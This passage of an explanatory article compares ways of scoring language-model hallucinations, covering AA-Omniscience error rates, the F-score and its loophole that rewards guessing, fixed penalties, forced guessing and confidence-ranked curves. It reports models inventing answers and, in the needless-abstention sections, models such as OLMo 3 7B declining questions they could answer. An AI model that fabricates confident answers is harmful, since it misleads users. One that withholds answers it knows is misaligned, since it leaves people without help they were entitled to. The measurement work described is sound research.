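The amount the model knows, k, cancels out. On hard questions with short, exact answers, a guess is rarely right, so q is close to zero and the rate is close to g, which is how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The error rate per question can't isolate g, because it also falls when k rises.

Google's next model shows why someone might want to look at the hallucination rate separately from accuracy. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a net score of 33, meaning its right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 33% of all questions. Its accuracy was not among the top three, so it can't have been higher than about 56%, the figure then listed for Gemini 3 Pro. It was therefore wrong on at most about 23% of the questions, and its hallucination rate can't have been much above 52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers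 than its predecessor without getting more questions right, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a hallucination rate of 51% and a better net score than larger versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. This is some evidence that the rate measures something other than knowledge.

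The Hacker News user sudosysgen gave another reason to care about this measure. Some questions concern events after a model's training data ends, and no model, however large, can know the answers without search. If all of a person's questions were like this, every model's accuracy would be close to zero, and the number of false answers would depend almost entirely on how often the model guessed. Haiku might well be a better choice than Gemini 3 Pro for this person, although either model might behave differently on questions about recent events than it did on AA-Omniscience.

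The derivation assumes that a model either has learned an answer or hasn't, and that it guesses only when it hasn't. Real models can also learn something false and repeat it with high confidence. Artificial Analysis counts such an answer in the same way as an invented one, though the model may have had no sign that it should abstain. So Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88% may include such mistakes, and it doesn't measure how often the model detected that it lacked an answer and responded anyway.

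### A reply from OpenAI

On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the user silvertaza wrote in the Hacker News launch thread that the model still had a "huge hallucination rate" of 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. In reply, tedsanders, who said elsewhere in the thread that he worked at OpenAI, offered what he called "a few biased defenses". He said that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, and that people should check anything important whether a model's hallucination rate is 30% or 70%.

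He also pointed out that the test runs without web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. The 86% is therefore limited evidence about ChatGPT, but Jackson and colleagues had argued that a model needs some knowledge to search well. In their example, a model asked about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol) will search for the wrong thing if it takes the abbreviation to mean "Multi Client Persistence".

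He objected that the grading gives no credit for hedged answers, such as "I think it's X, but to be honest I'm not sure." This is mostly right, though a response that begins by admitting ignorance can avoid an "incorrect" grade, as in the fake barns example. The grading has no scale that penalizes a hesitant wrong answer less than a confident one. He also wrote that a model that asks clarifying questions will do better even if it is just as likely to hallucinate once it has the clarification. The grading instructions bear this out, because they count a request for more context as not attempted.

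His remaining evidence was an internal OpenAI test made from ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations. He reported steady improvement on it from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but gave no figures. Choosing prompts because earlier models failed on them may make later models look better than they are, since some of those failures will have been due to chance. He ended by conceding that "Anthropic has done a great job here".

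The other error rates support that concession, though by a smaller margin. Claude Opus 4.7 had a net score of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36%, which imply that it got about 46% of the questions right and 20% wrong. GPT-5.5 got 57% right and 37% wrong. Its hallucination rate was 2.4 times as high as Opus's, but it gave only 1.9 times as many wrong answers per question asked and 1.3 times as many per question attempted. For every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave about 11 more right answers than Opus and 17 more wrong ones.

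### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test, which leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower as a result and that this doesn't mean they have become worse. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Removing easy questions from a test affects the three error rates differently. Suppose a model gets 57 of 100 questions right and 37 wrong and declines 6, and the testers then remove 20 of the questions it got right. Its errors per question rise from 37% to 46%, and its errors per attempt from 39% to 50%. Its wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not get right stay at 86%, because that measure excludes correct answers. But the share could change for a model that had failed some of the removed questions, so even this measure can't safely be compared across versions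 of the test.

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Artificial Analysis's summary gives two figures for each model, and the other figures in this table are calculated from them.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% |
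| Wrong, of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Wrong, of attempts | about 24% | about 7% |
| Error rate when not correct | about 69% | 11% |

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lower error rate by every method. A user who chose it over Fable 5.1 would get about 9 fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But Argon is not among the top three for net score, and since it gives so few wrong answers, it must have gotten fewer than half of the questions right. Per 100 questions, it gives at least 9 fewer right answers than Carbon and at most about 3 fewer wrong ones.

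## Single scores that set a price on a wrong answer

Choosing between two models often means accepting more wrong answers to get more right ones, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Accuracy and error rates don't show whether that trade is worthwhile, so some researchers use a single score that combines how much a model knows with how well it avoids guessing. Any such score depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how many right answers make up for a wrong one.

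### The F-score

Wei and colleagues summarize each model's SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. A harmonic mean is an average that falls closer to the smaller of two numbers, so a model needs to do reasonably well on both to get a high F-score.

Suppose a model answers c questions correctly and i incorrectly out of N. Its accuracy is c/N, and the correct share of its attempts is c/(c + i). The harmonic mean of the two is

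F = 2 / (N/c + (c + i)/c) = 2c / (N + c + i).

The F-score gives low scores to models that avoid errors by rarely or never answering. A model that answers one SimpleQA question correctly and declines the rest makes no errors, but its F-score is only about 0.05%. A model that never answers scores zero. The F-score also doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty for wrong answers, which may be part of its appeal.

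Haas and colleagues kept the F-score for SimpleQA Verified. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.6%, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3% and o3 with 51.9%. o3 got slightly more questions right than GPT-5, but the share it got wrong was about 4 percentage points higher, so ranking GPT-5 higher seems reasonable.

Small changes in grading also affect these scores. When Haas and colleagues allowed a range for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. That 1.9-point gain is more than half of its final lead over GPT-5, although GPT-5 presumably gained from the change too.

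### The loophole

Suppose a model guesses on a question that it would otherwise decline, and the guess has a chance q of being right. The guess adds 2q to the top of the fraction on average. It always adds 1 to the bottom, because the question already counts in N. The expected score is then

(2c + 2q) / (N + c + i + 1),

which is higher than the old score whenever q is greater than c/(N + c + i). That is exactly F/2. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains by guessing even when it is only 16% sure.

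Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the F-score that Adam Kalai of OpenAI pointed out to them. They say it gives a model an incentive to guess when it is at least 50% sure, but 50% is the break-even point only for a model with a perfect score. The highest F-score in their results was 44.8%, for o1-preview, so every model they tested would have raised its score by making guesses with a 23% chance of being right.

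The F-score therefore penalizes wrong answers by an amount that depends on the model. If a guess breaks even when it has an F/2 chance of being right, the penalty for a wrong answer must be F/(2 − F) times the credit for a right one. That is about 0.18 for a model with an F-score of 30% and 0.82 for one with 90%. This difference is hard to defend, since a false answer from a weak model harms its reader just as much as one from a strong model.

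Two pairs of models in the SimpleQA Verified results show how small the penalty for a wrong answer can be. The share of wrong answers below is the published attempt rate minus accuracy.

| Model | F-score | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2% | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.6% | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
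| o4-mini | 23.4% | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same F-score. Flash gives about 9 more right answers and 53 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so at this F-score one right answer makes up for about six wrong ones. GPT-5 mini gives 50 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini, but its F-score is only about one point higher.

### Phi-4

Microsoft ran into this problem with Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that without special training, the model would almost never respond that it didn't know an answer. Asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible name.

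Phi-4's developers tried to fix this in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. They ran Phi-4 several times on trivia questions to estimate how often it got each one right, then trained it to answer the questions it usually got right and decline the ones it usually got wrong. They also had GPT-4o alter real questions so that nobody could answer them, for example by replacing Amelia Earhart's name with "Edgar Greenwood" in a question about when she crossed the Atlantic, and trained Phi-4 to decline those. In a later round, they used pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer a correct answer to a refusal, and a refusal to a wrong answer.

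Phi-4 attempted fewer SimpleQA questions as post-training went on. Its F-score fell from 3.7% after the first stage to 3.0% at the end. Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size, scored 5.4%, and Phi-4's predecessor scored 7.6%. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 had scored higher than Qwen before post-training. They say they changed its behavior deliberately, to benefit users rather than to raise the benchmark score.

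Abdin and colleagues explain the lower score with a hypothetical model that always guesses and gets 6% of the questions right and 94% wrong. After training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the other 94%. It now gives 3 fewer right answers and 91 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, but its F-score falls from 6% to about 5.7%. They reasonably call the result "more user-friendly and responsible behavior".

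The example may make the real model look slightly better than it was. An F-score of 3.0% means that Phi-4 answered at most 3% of the questions correctly. Before post-training it rarely abstained, so its accuracy must have been close to its F-score, which was above 5.4%. Phi-4 therefore seems to have lost at least two fifths of its correct answers. Some of these were surely lucky guesses, as Abdin and colleagues argue, but others may have been things the model knew. They also warn that Phi-4 still sometimes makes up a biography when someone asks about a plausible name, so the training didn't eliminate the problem.

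### Charging a fixed penalty

Wei and colleagues also describe a score without the loophole. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs p points. If a model has a chance q of being right, answering earns q − p(1 − q) points on average. This is more than the zero points for abstaining when

q > p / (1 + p).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. For a given penalty, the threshold is the same for every model, regardless of its score on the rest of the test.

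Artificial Analysis and Anthropic use a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, which sets the penalty p for a wrong answer at 1. On this score, the hypothetical model in Microsoft's example improves from −88 to 0.

At p = 0 the score is plain accuracy, one of the older measures. As p grows, right answers matter less and less, until the score ranks models in the same order as another older measure, error rate per question.

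The table below applies two penalties to four of the models in SimpleQA's first results. The last two columns are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | F-score | Score at p = 1 | Score at p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 44.8% | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 38.4% | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 | −296.0 |
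| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 8.2% | −14.5 | −171.3 |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o is second by F-score and last of the four at p = 1. Claude 3 Haiku is last by F-score and first of the four at p = 9. (Of all eight models that Wei and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Sonnet does best at p = 9, with −168.0.)

Two models tie when the penalty p equals the difference in their right answers divided by the difference in their wrong ones. Of these four, o1-preview scores highest for penalties up to about 1.15, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from there to about 1.44, and Haiku above that. But a model that never answers beats all four once p exceeds about 0.89, so Sonnet and Haiku lead only at penalties where a user would do better to ask none of the four.

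These negative scores come from SimpleQA questions, which Wei and colleagues selected for difficulty, and all four models could well have scored above zero on easier ones. They also didn't tell the models about any penalty. If told that a wrong answer would lose 9 points, a model might have declined to answer more often.

### Who should choose the penalty

The right value of p depends on what the answers are for. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so the two tie when p is about 0.53 (9 divided by 17). Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, who will look everything up anyway, might set p close to zero and choose Fable. A nurse checking a drug dose should set p far higher and choose Carbon or neither model. Researchers' choices also vary widely. In one set of prompts, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025)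 deducts 100 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence.

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect the likely harm from an error, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They would rather set a somewhat arbitrary penalty and tell the model what it is.

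There is a good case for a fixed penalty on wrong answers, because any single ranking implies some penalty. Accuracy sets it at zero, and the F-score sets a different one for each model. A fixed penalty is at least the same for all models, and anyone who disagrees with its size can recalculate the scores from the shares of right and wrong answers. A net score is therefore much more useful when its publisher also reports accuracy.

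Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that the model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With this penalty, answering at confidence t earns 0 on average, the same as "I don't know". They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (Their paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, apparently by mistake.) A threshold of zero gives ordinary grading, where guessing is always worthwhile.

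Several exams for people have used similar rules, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The American Mathematics Competitions give 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 25%. Each question has five options, so a blind guess has a 20% chance of being right, just below that threshold. Abdin and colleagues included this rule in the prompt when they tested Phi-4 and other models on the 2024 competitions.

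If a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, no single model can be the best at every penalty unless it is always right. A model that guesses freely, for example, will do well when the penalty is low and badly when it is high. If the prompt states the threshold, developers can in principle aim for one model that is the best at every penalty, because it can answer whenever its chance of being right is above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavior "behavioral calibration" and suggest checking for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

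They want to add these instructions to tests that developers already care about, rather than create another hallucination test. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed marked responses only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues (2026) call tests with a stated penalty "open rubric" evaluations. They also change the units so that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing and an abstention earns t. The threshold for answering is still t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, summarizes Kalai and colleagues' trial on four leading models. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

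Moon then tested the idea on four small open models, each saved at three stages of training. The test had 1,000 short questions, and Moon tried different prompt formats on half of them. A model that follows the rule should abstain more often when the threshold goes up. When Moon raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the average abstention rate instead fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Changing the wording had a far larger effect. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one point. Other wordings of the rule at the 0.75 threshold produced average abstention rates from 9% to 35%, and a line that permitted abstaining without stating a threshold produced 55%. Someone who compared two models at a single threshold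 could easily mistake a model's response to the wording for caution about errors.

One version of a model also made decisions that didn't fit any fixed level of confidence on 40% of the questions. For example, it would decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one.

Moon also tested Phi-4, which abstained on 17% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 and on 14% at 0.9. When Moon told Phi-4 the probability that its answer was correct, it took the threshold into account. Phi-4 may therefore understand the rule but have trouble judging its own answers or using that judgment. Training a model to decline hard questions, as Microsoft did, evidently doesn't teach it to adjust to a stated penalty for wrong answers.

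Larger models also respond unevenly to instructions about when to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes multiple-choice tests in which the prompt told models to abstain below a given confidence. The prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases to find one that worked better. If a benchmark tailored its prompt to each model this way, the models would no longer be taking the same test, but using one prompt for all of them might penalize a model for misreading the instructions.

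*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly kept answering as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, so their average scores dropped below zero, especially on the harder tests. Adding a sentence that told them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty did not help.

Kalai and colleagues wanted a test of whether models adjust to the stakes, and so far many models fail it. If developers trained the tested models for ordinary benchmarks, the models had little reason to learn this skill. The results don't refute the proposal, but they make it less likely that adding a sentence to existing tests will produce a fair ranking straight away.

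Training may eventually help, but early attempts have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model to follow any threshold, after an earlier attempt with randomly chosen thresholds failed. It also cites an argument that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every penalty at once. Moon trained one small model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".

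The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question and then asked it whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these replies into probabilities, then withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. On average, this left answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, all 12 versions scored higher this way than with the "I abstain" line. But the method depends on having suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon based the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, at a threshold of 0.75, the average score was lower than if the models had never answered.

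## Making models answer everything, or comparing them at equal attempt rates

Accuracy, error rates and net scores can rank two models differently only when the models attempt different shares of a test. If two models attempt the same share and the first gets more of its attempts right, the first has higher accuracy and a lower error rate, both per question and per attempt. It also has a higher F-score and net score. Its error rate when not correct is lower too, unless both models answer everything, in which case that rate is 100% for both.

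Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that nobody can tell which of two models abstains better until both answer the same share of questions. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second correctly answers 72% of all questions, compared with about 5% for the first. The second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

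Researchers can equalize attempt rates by telling every model to guess, or by keeping only each model's most confident answers.

### Telling every model to guess

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs SimpleQA Verified on models from many companies and reports accuracy rather than the F-score. It used to prompt each model with only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Declined questions add nothing to accuracy, so the two Claude models' low scores could reflect missing knowledge or a tendency to decline questions they could have answered.

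On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction after each question, on the advice of Generality Labs. The instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty, that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and that it should give its single best guess. Epoch AI chose this wording after testing 12 models on all 1,000 questions with each of nine candidate instructions and with no instruction. With the instruction, the models it retested declined to answer under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%. Epoch AI then retired all the scores it had measured without the instruction.

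Under the new procedure, accuracy is 13% for Haiku 4.5 (Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5*), 31% for Sonnet 4.5 (Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*), and 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). Because all three models now have to guess, Gemini's large lead mostly reflects greater knowledge.

The retired scores would show how much accuracy each model gained from guessing. Without them, the old attempt rates at least limit how high the old error rates could have been. Haiku attempted only 18% of the bare questions, so it can't have been wrong on more than 18% of them. If it now answers nearly everything, it is wrong on about 86%, so a few added sentences have raised its error rate per question to at least about 4.8 times what it was.

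Kalai and colleagues come closest to a published before-and-after comparison. They found that gpt-5-thinking-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the prompt asked for a best guess. They see no conflict between guessing on request and being humble otherwise, "just as people guess more on exams than in everyday settings".

Forced guessing works well for Epoch AI's purpose, which is to measure knowledge for an index of general capability, but it works badly for measuring hallucinations. When a model answers everything, its error rates per question and per attempt are both 100% minus its accuracy, so they add no information beyond accuracy. A wrong guess that the user asked for is also hardly a hallucination, because the model isn't presenting it as true. People who ask Haiku and Gemini hard questions without Epoch AI's instruction will see very different behavior, which the new scores don't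 measure.

### How much the prompt decides

Testers now prompt models in at least three ways. In the ordinary SimpleQA test, the model sees only the question. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to admit when it doesn't know the answer, and Epoch AI tells it to guess. One model could therefore have three quite different attempt rates on the same questions.

Moon measured how much a change of instruction can affect the behavior of small open models. In one comparison, Moon took a prompt with no scoring rule and added only the line that limits replies to an answer or "I abstain". Average abstention on 500 questions rose from 4% to 54% across 12 versions of four models. The results below are for the final versions of three of these models and for three others that Moon tested separately.

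| Model | Abstention without the line | Abstention with the line |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 81% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 30% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 58% |

Of these six models, OLMo 2 abstained least without the line and most with it. Someone who wanted the most cautious model would choose OLMo 3 based on the test without the line, but OLMo 2 based on the test with it.

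An attempt rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Models differ widely even when the prompt is the same. Given the same bare question, Haiku declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, and the same added line raised abstention by 80 points in OLMo 2 and 12 in Phi-4. An instruction that works on one model may barely affect another, as with GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

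*I-CALM* (2026) uses this sensitivity to choose a balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors, changing only the wording of the prompt and not the model. A company that builds a chatbot can do the same, so a published attempt rate may not hold under the company's own instructions. The bare question is closest of the three to what most people type, and it seems the best default for comparing hallucinations. AA-Omniscience's instruction is a better guide for a company that plans to tell its chatbot to admit ignorance.

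### Needless abstentions

When a model declines a question, it may be unable to answer correctly, or it may be able to but abstain anyway. The usual grades don't distinguish these cases, but a tester can ask the question again and tell the model to guess. If the guess is right, the abstention was probably unnecessary.

In Moon's results, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions when given the "I abstain" line and told to answer only above 50% confidence. When told never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right. It had therefore withheld about 155 right answers the first time, while giving only 17 answers in total.

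Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, count needless abstentions when comparing ways to make a model more cautious. They run the original model first, and if it answers a question correctly but the cautious version declines it, they count a needless abstention. They then combine two shares in a single score. One is the share of attempts that are right, and the other is the share of known answers that the model actually gives:

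right ÷ (right + needlessly withheld).

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on a set of trivia questions. "Knowledge probing" trains the model to decline questions it previously got wrong. With "self-consistency", the model declines when several of its answers to the same question disagree. VeriFY, which Altinisik and colleagues developed, trains the model to check its answer with a second question. The figures for VeriFY come from one of its three versions.

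| Version | Right | Wrong | Needless abstentions | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 38.5% |
| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| VeriFY | 50.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 28.0% |

The original model was right on 55.5% of the questions, wrong on 40.5%, and declined 4%.

Self-consistency has by far the lowest error rate per question. It also has the lowest per attempt, at about 10%, compared with 15% for knowledge probing and 22% for VeriFY. But it declined 83% of the questions and withheld nearly three quarters of the answers that the original model got right. It chose what to decline only a little better than chance, withholding 41 right answers per 100 questions, compared with about 46 if it had declined the same share at random. VeriFY declined 36% of the questions and withheld only 8 right answers per 100 questions, compared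 with about 20 if it had declined at random.

Self-consistency did much better with some larger models. On Gemma 2 9B, it needlessly withheld answers to only 4.4% of the questions, slightly fewer than the same version of VeriFY did.

Counting this way probably overstates the problem, because a forced answer can be right by luck. Suppose a model declines 20 questions, each of which it has a 20% chance of getting right. If forced to answer, it will get about four right, and a tester will count those as needless abstentions. But if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model was right to decline all 20. To judge whether an abstention was a mistake, a tester needs to know how likely the withheld answer was to be correct, as well as whether it was correct.

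### Ranking answers by confidence

Classifier researchers have long taken confidence into account when comparing systems. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970), who derived the best rule for balancing errors against declined cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) described it as a trade-off between coverage (the attempt rate) and risk (here, the error rate per attempt), and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep neural networks. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate per attempt at every possible attempt rate.

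To draw one, a tester has the model answer all N questions and records how confident it is in each answer. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and writes 1 beside each wrong answer and 0 beside each right one. If e₁ is the mark for the most confident answer, e₂ for the next, and so on, then keeping only the top k answers gives

attempt rate = k / N, error rate per attempt = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k.

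Repeating this for every k from 1 to N gives the whole curve. The curve can't start at zero because the error rate of a model that never answers is undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) draws its curves by moving a confidence threshold from 0 to 1. It also reports error rates at attempt rates of 80% and 90%, so readers can compare systems at a single attempt rate.

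In an invented example, model X answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, while model Y answers 60 and gets 12 wrong. Among X's 60 most confident answers, only 9 are wrong.

| | X, all answers | Y, all answers | X, 60 most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 48 | 51 |
| Wrong | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| Not attempted | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Error rate per question | 30% | 12% | 9% |
| Error rate per attempt | 33% | 20% | 15% |
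| Error rate when not correct | 75% | 23% | 18% |
| Net score | 30 | 36 | 42 |

When neither model's number of answers is restricted, Y has the better net score and is lower on all three error rates. When X is limited to as many answers as Y, X is better on every measure, including accuracy. The 30 answers this removes include 21 wrong ones, and X's confidence was lower for those 30 than for the rest. X's confidence is therefore informative enough for it to abstain well, but X still answers those questions when its answers aren't limited.

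A developer who can add a confidence threshold should prefer X. Someone who uses the models without changing them should probably still prefer Y, unless wrong answers do little harm, because X will give 30 wrong answers per 100 questions. The comparison at equal attempt rates shows how X could perform with a different answering policy, but users benefit only after someone changes the policy.

The choice of attempt rate can also change which model does better, because curves sometimes cross. If Y made one error in its 30 most confident answers and X made three, Y would be better for someone who wanted only 30 answers. Averaging over the whole curve avoids choosing a rate, but it gives a lot of weight to the few most confident answers, the problem Traub and colleagues found with classifiers.

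### Curves for language models

Zhang and colleagues drew such curves for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of closed-book questions. They tested whether training a model to abstain works better than withholding the original model's least confident answers. A model trained to abstain has one attempt rate, so they compared it with the original model at that rate.

The following results are for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions. TruthRL and UCPO are methods of training a model to abstain. The last column comes from ranking the original model's answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times.

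| Training method | Attempt rate | Error rate per attempt | Original model's error rate at the same attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | 74.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| TruthRL | 90.1% | 10.8% | 13.5% |

UCPO has the lower error rate per attempt, but withholding a quarter of the original model's answers would have given practically the same result. TruthRL improved on the original model by nearly 3 points. UCPO's apparent lead could therefore come entirely from answering less. These results don't prove that TruthRL would beat UCPO if both answered 74% of the questions, because each trained model was measured at only one answer rate.

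Zhang and colleagues also separated better answering from better abstaining. Let c be the attempt rate and E the original model's error rate when it answers everything. Let G be the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of attempts. Let D be the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. The new error rate per attempt is

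E/c − G − D(1 − c)/c.

At a fixed attempt rate, the error rate can fall only if G or D rises. Across the nine combinations of model and question set, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy, so the two were about equally good at choosing what to decline. D was only 59.5% when the confidence signal was the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from G, which averaged about 5 percentage points. This means TruthRL mostly taught the model to answer better, although it was presented as a way to teach a model when to abstain.

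Moon found a similar illusion when comparing instructions with an external confidence threshold. At a stated threshold of 50%, 7% of questions got answers with the "I abstain" line, and 82% of those answers were right. With the external threshold, 46% of questions got answers, and 71% of those were right. The line was more accurate per attempt, but when Moon compared the two methods at equal attempt rates, there was no clear difference in how well they chose which questions to answer.

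The main practical difficulty is finding a good measure of confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. At an attempt rate of 80%, its error rate was 36.9% with a confidence signal based on average word probabilities, and 27.1% with one based on the model checking its own answers. With errors limited to 10%, the model could answer under 1% of the questions using the first signal and 46% using the second. On another test, TruthfulQA, a third signal beat both. A curve therefore reflects the confidence signal as well as the model, and a model can do worse in a comparison because the tester chose a signal that suits it badly.

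*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) also gives curves for longer answers from five models, using a method that makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. When the researchers instead wrote the confidence threshold into prompts for two of the models, raising the threshold did not consistently reduce errors.

Published results for the leading commercial models seldom include any confidence signal. The counts of right, wrong and declined answers on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience give only one point per model, which is not enough to draw the rest of the curve. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024, it did ask models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, to check whether the percentages were accurate. A tester could rank answers by such percentages, but Moon found that small open models reported close to the maximum for most answers, which makes those answers hard to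 rank. Semantic entropy may be more practical because it requires only repeated answers to the same question. An outside tester could compute it for a commercial model without access to its internal workings, at several times the cost of an ordinary test.

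## Scoring biographies claim by claim

A model can avoid errors on a short question by declining to answer or being vague. On a biography, it can also avoid them by writing less. Longer answers have more chances to be wrong, so researchers usually compare them by factual precision, the share of a response's claims that a reference source supports. This removes the direct effect of length, but length still affects precision indirectly because the claims a model adds to a longer answer tend to be less reliable.

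### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known measure of this kind in *FActScore*. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from very famous to very obscure, and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. They excluded responses in which the model declined to answer. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, split each sentence of the remaining biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Human annotators corrected the results, and others checked each claim against English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

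Suppose a model agrees to write about m people, and the biography of person i contains nᵢ claims, of which Wikipedia supports sᵢ. The model's score is

FActScore = (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + sₘ/nₘ) / m.

The formula excludes people the model declined to write about. It gives each biography the same weight, so one with 10 claims counts as much as one with 60.

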